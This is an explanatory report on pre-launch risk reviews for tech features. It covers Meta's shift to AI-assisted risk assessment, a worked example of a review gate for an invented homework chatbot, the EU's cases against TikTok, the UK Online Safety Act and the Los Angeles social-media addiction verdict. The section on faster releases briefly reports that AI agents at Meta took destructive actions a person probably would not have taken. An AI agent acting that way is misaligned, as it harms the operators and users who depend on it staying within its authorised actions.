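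Microsoft has a stricter policy for its most capable models. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. It has also declined to build some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But the release chapter of its 2026 report gives the number of reviews without the number of refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often a review stops a launch.

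*Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how Microsoft escalates difficult cases. A "Responsible AI Champ" gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and checks whether an earlier case provides an answer. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group on sensitive uses. Checking precedents saves time and makes it harder for a persuasive manager to have a product treated differently from a similar one. A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer sits above the working group and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Quarterly meetings are frequent enough for setting policy but not for resolving a dispute about next week's launch.

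Raji and colleagues give their auditors no veto. The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, who can then fix or abandon the product. Raji and colleagues also borrow the design history file, a collection of documents used for medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. A consequence review should record in this file any objections and who made them. OpenAI and its employees later gave different accounts of whether testers had raised sycophancy before the launch, and a dated note would have settled the matter.

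A power to delay may be more useful than a veto. Reviewers will hesitate to block a launch after months of work because something feels slightly off, but they might well ask for three more days to find out why. The delay should have a time limit and lead to a decision by someone more senior, or a team could wait until the reviewer gives up.

### Meta's plan to automate its reviews

Meta's reviews grew out of a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, over how the company handled personal information. A 2019 settlement for breaching that agreement cost Meta $5 billion and required independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Until 2025, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users.

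NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met these requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk.

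Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and would automate only low-risk ones, leaving "novel and complex issues" to people. But the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods, which are hard to call low-risk. NPR linked the plan to competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI.

A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more things with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks. Another former employee called Meta's plan to automate risk assessments almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of its launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their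 authority to delay launches. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more positive about automation, which she thought could cut duplicated work if people kept a check on it.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. People write the rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. A person reviews anything the software flags or the rules don't cover.

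This defence is reasonable for routine requirements. Software that applies a deletion rule every time may well be more reliable than a busy reviewer who has to remember it. But the software depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire, and teams will soon learn which answers get instant approval. It is also hard to write a rule in advance for a feature that works as intended but makes people worse off.

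Meta says it audits the automated decisions. Suppose it automates 18,000 assessments a year and wrongly treats 0.5% of them as routine, so 90 risky features get no human review. An audit of a random 5% of the automated decisions would find four or five of them. This would give Meta a rough idea of its error rate, but most of the 90 would still launch unexamined. To stop more of them, Meta would have to use the audit to improve the questionnaire, or pick cases to audit by their likely harm.

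### What has happened at Meta since

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance puts the cuts at more than 100 people but doubts that AI was the main cause, since Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s and the published parts of Protti's memo refer only to automation. The cuts were probably a small part of the whole programme, as Meta's undated *Privacy Progress Update* lists over 3,000 people who work mainly on privacy.

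By March 2026, AI was doing a first pass on most of Meta's risk reviews, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new or high-impact cases. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He says the results are dramatically better but gives no figures on how many problems the old and new systems caught or missed.

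Meta's content moderation is an imperfect comparison, because deciding whether to remove a post differs from reviewing a feature. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports employees' complaints that AI moderators miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. Both could be true, because a system can do better than people on the many easy cases and worse on the few hard ones, where a launch review needs good judgement.

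### Keeping up with faster releases

AI now helps companies write code much faster, so reviewers could face far more work. A Reuters investigation, summarised in InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), found that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by 36%. At these growth rates, a company with the same number of staff would have about 69% less time per review if it reviewed every code change, but 26% less if it reviewed features instead.

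Major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%. If these figures cover the same year, there were about as many incidents per released feature as before, but each took roughly a fifth longer to fix. Some of the damage came from AI agents that took destructive actions a person probably would not have taken. These figures don't show whether automated reviews let through more harmful features, since they count breakdowns and leaks, and a feature can harm its users without causing either.

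Protti describes one way to keep up, which is to have AI check proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. This should work well for catching missing safeguards, but it can't speed up evidence that depends on how people behave. The homework team's A/B test takes four weeks however quickly the engineer works. If the build used to take six weeks and now takes one, the test goes from 40% of the total time to 80%, and it will look like the main obstacle to launching.

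### Deadlines, targets and the people who review

Zvika Krieger was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, the year the company disbanded that group. He told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that privacy is "not what they are incentivized to prioritize". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some past self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks, but accepted that automation could streamline parts of the process.

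Krieger and the other critics in NPR's report are few, most are anonymous, and some may want to defend their former work. But their account is plausible. If a manager's bonus depends on launching this quarter, and an honest answer on a form would delay the launch by two weeks, some managers will find a reason to answer differently.

Reviewers respond to targets too. If their company judges them by how many reviews they finish, they will tend to approve features quickly, and if it judges them only by what goes wrong after launch, they will tend to block too many. It would be better to have someone check a sample of their approvals and refusals a few months later. Reviewers' pay and promotion should not depend on the manager whose feature they are reviewing.

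The history of Meta's teams suggests that a review group is less likely to be closed if someone outside the company requires its work. Meta was free to close its responsible innovation group, but a settlement requires it to have a privacy programme. Even so, the settlement didn't stop Meta from automating privacy reviews or cutting staff.

### The case against a strong gate

Delay is the most serious drawback of a gate, because users wait for good features as well as bad ones. Suppose a company plans 100 features, 95 good and 5 harmful. Each good feature provides one unit of benefit a week. A review takes two weeks and catches 60% of the harmful features, each of which would otherwise stay up for eight weeks.

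Reviewing all 100 features delays the 95 good ones by two weeks each, which loses 190 weeks of benefit. It prevents 5 × 0.6 × 8 = 24 weeks of harm. The review is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful feature's weekly harm is at least about eight times a good feature's weekly benefit. For minor changes to a shopping app, that may rarely be true.

The calculation changes a lot if the company can sort features by risk. Suppose it uses a few questions to select 20 features, which include 4 of the 5 harmful ones. Reviewing only those 20 takes 32 units and prevents about 19 weeks of harm, so it is worthwhile if a harmful feature does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. Reviewing the other 80 as well would take another 158 units, with a 60% chance of catching the fifth harmful feature. The sorting matters more here than the thoroughness of the review, so a company should regularly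 review a few features it has classified as safe.

A required review can also become a formality. Raji and colleagues recommend that checklists ask people to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Microsoft's short factual questions serve a different purpose. They help decide whether a feature needs a review, and short answers are fine for that. During the review, asking "How would this metric rise if students learned nothing?" gets more useful answers than asking "Have you considered misuse?"

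A harder objection to answer is that some harms appear only in real use, as when political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's formula. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) similarly says that the risks of AI agents can change as they interact with users and other systems, so companies need to monitor the agents and step in after release.

A staged release is a partial solution because it lets a company learn from real use while few people are exposed. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, to an early-access programme in March 2026 and to everyone else in June. In May, it offered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to a limited number of American adults, the group it had done its user research with. But early users may be more enthusiastic or skilled than later ones, so a feature that causes no problems in the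 first stage may still cause them after the wider release.

A staged release works better if the team decides beforehand what result would stop it. Under Microsoft's 2022 Standard, teams assessing fairness document any minimum level of performance for every group of users and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Setting limits like these also shortens arguments, because people have to agree on how much harm is acceptable before anyone knows whose feature will fail.

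### The homework team's gate

The invented homework team now wants to test its revised feature, which shows suggestions only after a student has typed an attempt. Before the test starts, the company agrees on a review that the feature must pass before it ships. The product manager has promised more messages, so the reviewer will be the head of teaching, who has no message target and doesn't report to the product manager.

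| Part of the gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to the counting rule, the model's instructions or training, or whatever chooses the suggestions |
| Other changes | The team launches them itself, and the head of teaching checks one in ten afterwards |
| Evidence | The team's written record, the teachers' ratings and the A/B test |
| Limits | The data rule out a loss of more than 1 point in quiz questions solved, and messages stay at or below 14 a week |
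| Time | The head of teaching answers within five working days; if not, the chief executive decides |
| Power to delay | Up to ten working days for any written concern, even without numbers |
| Overruling | Only the chief executive, in writing, with the reason and a date to look again |
| Release | 5% of students for two weeks, then half, then everyone except the holdout group |

The trigger doesn't include "used by children" because that condition wouldn't help sort the features of a school chatbot, which would all meet it.

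Suppose the new test finds that the share of quiz questions solved fell by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +0.1. The feature misses its limit by 0.1 points, and the product manager argues that this is close enough with exams three weeks away. The head of teaching holds the launch and asks for a second test of the same size. If the combined estimate is still −0.5, the interval will be roughly −0.9 to −0.1. The feature would then pass the limit, but the company would also know that it does a little harm. The head of teaching could still object in writing, and the chief executive would then have to decide whether the extra messages are worth that harm and sign the decision.

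## What the law requires before a feature is released

The homework company adopted its review gate voluntarily and could drop it at any time. The European Union and the United Kingdom, however, require certain online services to assess risks before they release some kinds of feature. In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from lawsuits filed after harm has occurred.

### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

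The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, describes these as services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the EU's population. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all qualify, but the invented homework chatbot, with 400,000 students, is far too small.

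Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" that come from the design of their service, its algorithms or the way people use it. The risks include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public security. They also include harm to public health, minors and users' physical and mental well-being, the category most relevant to engagement metrics.

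A company must carry out this assessment at least once a year, and before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and a breach can cost up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

This rule is probably the closest that current law comes to requiring a consequence review. It applies even when nobody attacks the service and every post on it is legal. But the DSA doesn't define "critical impact", and the company is the first to judge whether a feature will have one. A team therefore has to do a brief assessment to find out whether it must do a full one, and the regulator may learn of a wrong answer only after the launch. The first case closed under the DSA was about this problem.

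### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok released TikTok Lite, a version of its app for slow connections, in France and Spain. *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2024), the European Commission's official summary of its decision in the case, describes the app's rewards programme. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. They could exchange the points for gift cards or for virtual coins to send to creators. According to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, TikTok restricted the rewards to adults who had verified their age, counted at most an hour of watching a day, and capped earnings at about one euro a day.

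The programme paid people directly to raise TikTok's engagement. If a workshop group had been asked to list the cheapest ways to multiply watch time, it might well have put this near the top. Paying for likes may also make them less informative, because people will like videos they don't care about, and a recommender system trained on those likes would then predict their tastes less accurately.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, acted within weeks. Lacourt (2024) reports in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* that on 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the app. TikTok missed that deadline and an extended one. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok said it was disappointed and pointed to the age restriction and the daily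 limit. It submitted an assessment the next day, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2024), and by 24 April it had voluntarily suspended the programme in the EU.

The Commission said TikTok had launched the programme without diligently assessing its risks, especially the risk of addiction. TikTok replied that it had no legal duty to go further than its preliminary analysis, which had concluded that the programme should not have a critical impact. Mateescu (2025), in *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, quotes a passage of the decision about a TikTok document dated 31 March 2024, which the company said set out this analysis. TikTok had therefore apparently considered the question before launch. The Commission's preliminary view was that the programme probably would have a critical impact, because it combined several ways of keeping people in the app.

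In July, TikTok offered to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, the Commission made both promises legally binding on 5 August, 105 days after it had opened the case. TikTok admitted no breach, and Communications Daily (2024) reports that the Commission found none and imposed no fine.

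In its decision, the Commission wrote that a function which directly rewards regular or prolonged use of TikTok may have a critical impact, so TikTok must report to the Commission before launching such a function. It also thought that extra safeguards could not have fixed the programme, because the risk came from the rewards. Other companies could turn this reasoning into one of the short factual questions they use to decide which features get a full review: "Does the user receive anything of value for spending more time?"

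### The findings against TikTok's main app

TikTok Lite was a new feature in two countries, and TikTok could give it up without much loss. The Commission's other case, which it opened in February 2024, covers several aspects of the main app, including whether its design is addictive. The Commission issued preliminary findings on that question two years later.

Those findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could easily measure both. Total minutes watched doesn't show whether use rose at 2 a.m. or at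 5 p.m., a difference that matters for a fourteen-year-old.

The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

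The Commission issued further findings in July, on the protection of minors. On 6 November it found, again provisionally, that the recommender system behind TikTok's For You feed can lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about, for example, weight loss, the system treats this as a positive sign of interest and recommends more. This is a familiar problem with proxy metrics. Watching usually indicates interest, but a person with an eating disorder may keep watching videos that make them worse.

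Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials built their case by obtaining internal documents and data, and by analysing around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because they claimed that harmless-looking videos do damage through repetition. They found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

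One official said the investigators hadn't really needed the exact algorithm. This suggests that a company could run a similar test before launch without understanding everything inside its recommender. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This would probably help, but stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter feeds by stated preference, the feeds became less angry but more one-sided.

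TikTok also rejected the November findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, so neither set of findings establishes that TikTok broke the law.

### Evidence about the wrong videos

TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid recommending too many such videos in a row. TikTok rated the wider category of online engagement risks as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report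 closely.

Isola points out that the evidence for the lower rating draws on removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models act on videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals can't show whether the models work.

Suppose a teenager's feed contains 42 videos about sadness in a day, 2 of which break the rules. TikTok could remove both, report a 100% removal rate, and still show the teenager the other 40.

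Isola finds similar gaps elsewhere in the report. TikTok doesn't specify how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by how they affect feeds. It also gives a single set of ratings to a category that includes dangerous challenges and social comparison as well as repeated content, so a reader can't tell how it rated rabbit holes alone.

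TikTok could test its dispersion models directly without much difficulty. It could create accounts that linger on every permitted video about sadness, then count how many of the next 100 recommendations are on the same theme, with the models on and off. A drop from 60 to 20 with the models on would give TikTok a good case for its rating, but a drop from 60 to 55 would mean the models were hardly working, however many other videos the moderators had removed. TikTok may have run such tests internally, but a regulator can't give it credit for results it leaves out of its assessment.

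### The British duty to reassess

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires a company to carry out a further risk assessment before it makes a "significant change" to any aspect of a service's design or operation. The assessment must cover illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to children. The company must keep a written record of each assessment. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company for breaching these duties, up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

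The Act has no minimum number of users, so it covers far more companies than Article 34 does. Its trigger is also somewhat easier to apply, because a team usually knows when it is making a large change, even if it has no idea what the change will do. Ofcom's guidance treats a change as likely to be significant if, for example, it affects a substantial share of users or a vulnerable group such as children. Small changes made one at a time can still avoid the trigger.

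The assessment for children must also consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay, which is the Act's own example. The assessment therefore covers engagement, but only where it affects the risk from content. The Act less clearly covers a feature that keeps children up until midnight watching harmless maths videos.

The Act might not cover the homework chatbot at all. It was written for search engines and for services where users can encounter each other's posts, whereas the students exchange messages only with the software. The A/B test found that students could solve a smaller share of quiz questions. That harm has nothing to do with illegal or harmful content, so neither the EU's duty nor the UK's would have required anyone to look for it, even if the Act did apply.

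### The Los Angeles verdict

Since 1996, a US federal law called Section 230 has protected technology companies from liability for what their users post. A lawsuit in Los Angeles avoided that protection by blaming the design of the apps rather than users' posts. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called KGM in court papers, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and had developed depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters had made the apps too hard for a child to stop using.

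On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for negligent design. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (*Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, Michigan Public, 2026). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

The companies' goals for keeping young users were an important part of the evidence. In one internal Meta document, the jury read that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Most dashboards would show this as a success, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

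Mark Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority. If people weren't having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" His question assumes that retention measures well-being. That is often true of adults choosing a music service, but the plaintiff's case was that she kept using Instagram while it made her miserable.

Meta and Google also had substantial arguments about causation. They pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor in the plaintiff's problems. They argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The jury had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not whether the apps were the only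 or main cause. Its verdict concerns one person and can't show how often such harm occurs.

*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported in early June that the companies had asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. The judge refused that month, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). Both companies appealed in July, and a higher court could still overturn the result.

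The $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others. Similar awards in all of them would total $12 billion. That is very unlikely, since the facts differ and many plaintiffs would lose or settle for less, but even a tenth of that total would be enough to get the attention of the people who approve launches.

### What two European proposals would add

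Neither of these proposals is law, and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states may change them considerably.

The Commission introduced the first, the KIDS Act, in September 2026. Martin reports that it would stop platforms from choosing what children see based solely on engagement signals, and that officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would be unusual because it regulates the metric itself, but its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely". A platform that gave 95% of the weight in its ranking to viewing time and 5% to a survey would no longer be relying solely on engagement, but its feed would hardly change. The final text would need to set a minimum weight for other signals or, preferably, require a test of what children actually see.

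The second is the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission proposed on 11 November. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new ban would cover every business that deals with consumers online, whatever its size, so a company selling a homework chatbot to families would have to comply. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. Two days before the proposal came out, Isola expected that it would also give people effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

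A ban on manipulative interfaces would give reviewers a clearer rule than "assess the risks", at least for obvious cases such as a teaser that promises an answer and doesn't provide one. It would help less with suggested questions that are honest and well written but lead students to think less for themselves. Companies would also have little time to prepare, since the rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force.

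### Real checks or paperwork

Most outside readers of the risk reports published so far are unimpressed. Isola compared the reports of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that compliance often looks "largely symbolic". The Facebook and Instagram reports had no separate section analysing harm to well-being from features that drive engagement. TikTok added a category for online well-being in 2024, after the Commission began investigating it, but its safeguards hardly changed the following year.

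Campaign groups reached similar conclusions. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* summarises a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which judged the assessments unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, on risks to elections and public debate, found that platforms still blame these risks mainly on "bad actors". A company that looks only for bad actors will miss the harm that its own metric causes even when nobody misbehaves.

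The Commission and national regulators were more positive in their first joint report on these risks, judging the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. But the report relied on data from the platforms, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The Commission's later findings against TikTok are also in tension with the report's judgement.

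None of these reviewers could see the effect that would matter most, which is a team dropping a feature because the assessment looks bad. The public never hears of these features, of which there may be dozens or none, so published reports can make the duty look less useful than it is.

The TikTok cases suggest that the duty works best on a new, separate feature that a regulator notices quickly. TikTok suspended the rewards within a week of the Commission's first request and has permanently withdrawn them from the EU. But this took a threat of suspension, because TikTok's own preliminary assessment had not stopped the programme from launching. For the main feed, the process has taken more than two and a half years, and no final decision has yet required TikTok to change anything. The TikTok Lite case also did not end the practice of rewarding users with points, and in February 2026 the Commission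 opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein over similar rewards.

A regulator could make the paperwork more useful by asking for results, such as the number of similar videos a vulnerable user sees in a row, instead of descriptions such as "We have dispersion models". Any company can write that description, but the regulator can check the number with its own test accounts. Companies would then optimise that number as well, so the regulator would have to vary its tests.

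### Whether a written review can hurt the company in court

Lawyers sometimes advise against writing down a product's possible harms because plaintiffs can use the records in court. In his closing argument at the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer pointed the jury to internal documents that he said showed executives had known about the harm. Because of Section 230, plaintiffs tend to base their arguments on design, so they will ask for records of design decisions.

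The risk is greatest when a company identifies a harm and launches anyway. Under California law, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and conscious disregard for people's safety can count as malice. A review that the company ignored is good evidence of that disregard. The Commission used TikTok's own assessments similarly, noting that the company had identified some of the problems but had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards.

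Internal reviews can also become public without a trial. Martin mentions one that Bloomberg obtained, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, for whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. A company needs a comparison to learn whether a safeguard works, but a platform as large as TikTok could have used a far smaller group. A test that withholds a safeguard also needs a much stronger justification than one that withholds a new button, and a rule for ending it early.

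A company also takes a legal risk if it writes nothing down. Under Article 34, failing to assess a risk can itself be a breach, and UK law requires a written record. In a negligence case, a jury can consider what a careful company should have known, so ignorance is a poor defence if the company would have found the harm in an hour's workshop.

Whether a review lowers a company's expected legal damages depends on how often the company fixes the harms it finds. Suppose a harmful feature would cost the company $1 million in expected damages if it never looked for the harm, $3 million if it found the harm and launched anyway, and nothing if it found the harm and fixed it. The review then lowers expected damages if the company fixes more than two-thirds of the harms it finds. These figures are invented, but in general, reviews should increase legal risk mainly for companies that don't intend to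 act on the findings.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for honest companies. A good workshop may list eighty plausible harms, of which perhaps two will happen, and a lawyer can later point to those two on the list. Having lawyers run the review offers limited protection, because legal privilege generally covers confidential legal advice and not the underlying facts. The team can protect itself better by recording, for every harm it decides not to act on, how likely it thought the harm was, why it accepted the risk, and what evidence would change its mind. It should also compare the list with the company's advertising. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case after finding that it had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were.

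The homework team's record so far would look quite good in court, because it shows that the team predicted a harm, found it in the A/B test and didn't ship the feature. The chief executive may now have to sign an approval that is harder to defend, for a revised version that probably lowers quiz results by half a point. In it, the chief executive will need to explain why the extra messages are worth that drop to the students. If the only reason anyone can think of is the quarterly target, the company would do better not to launch.
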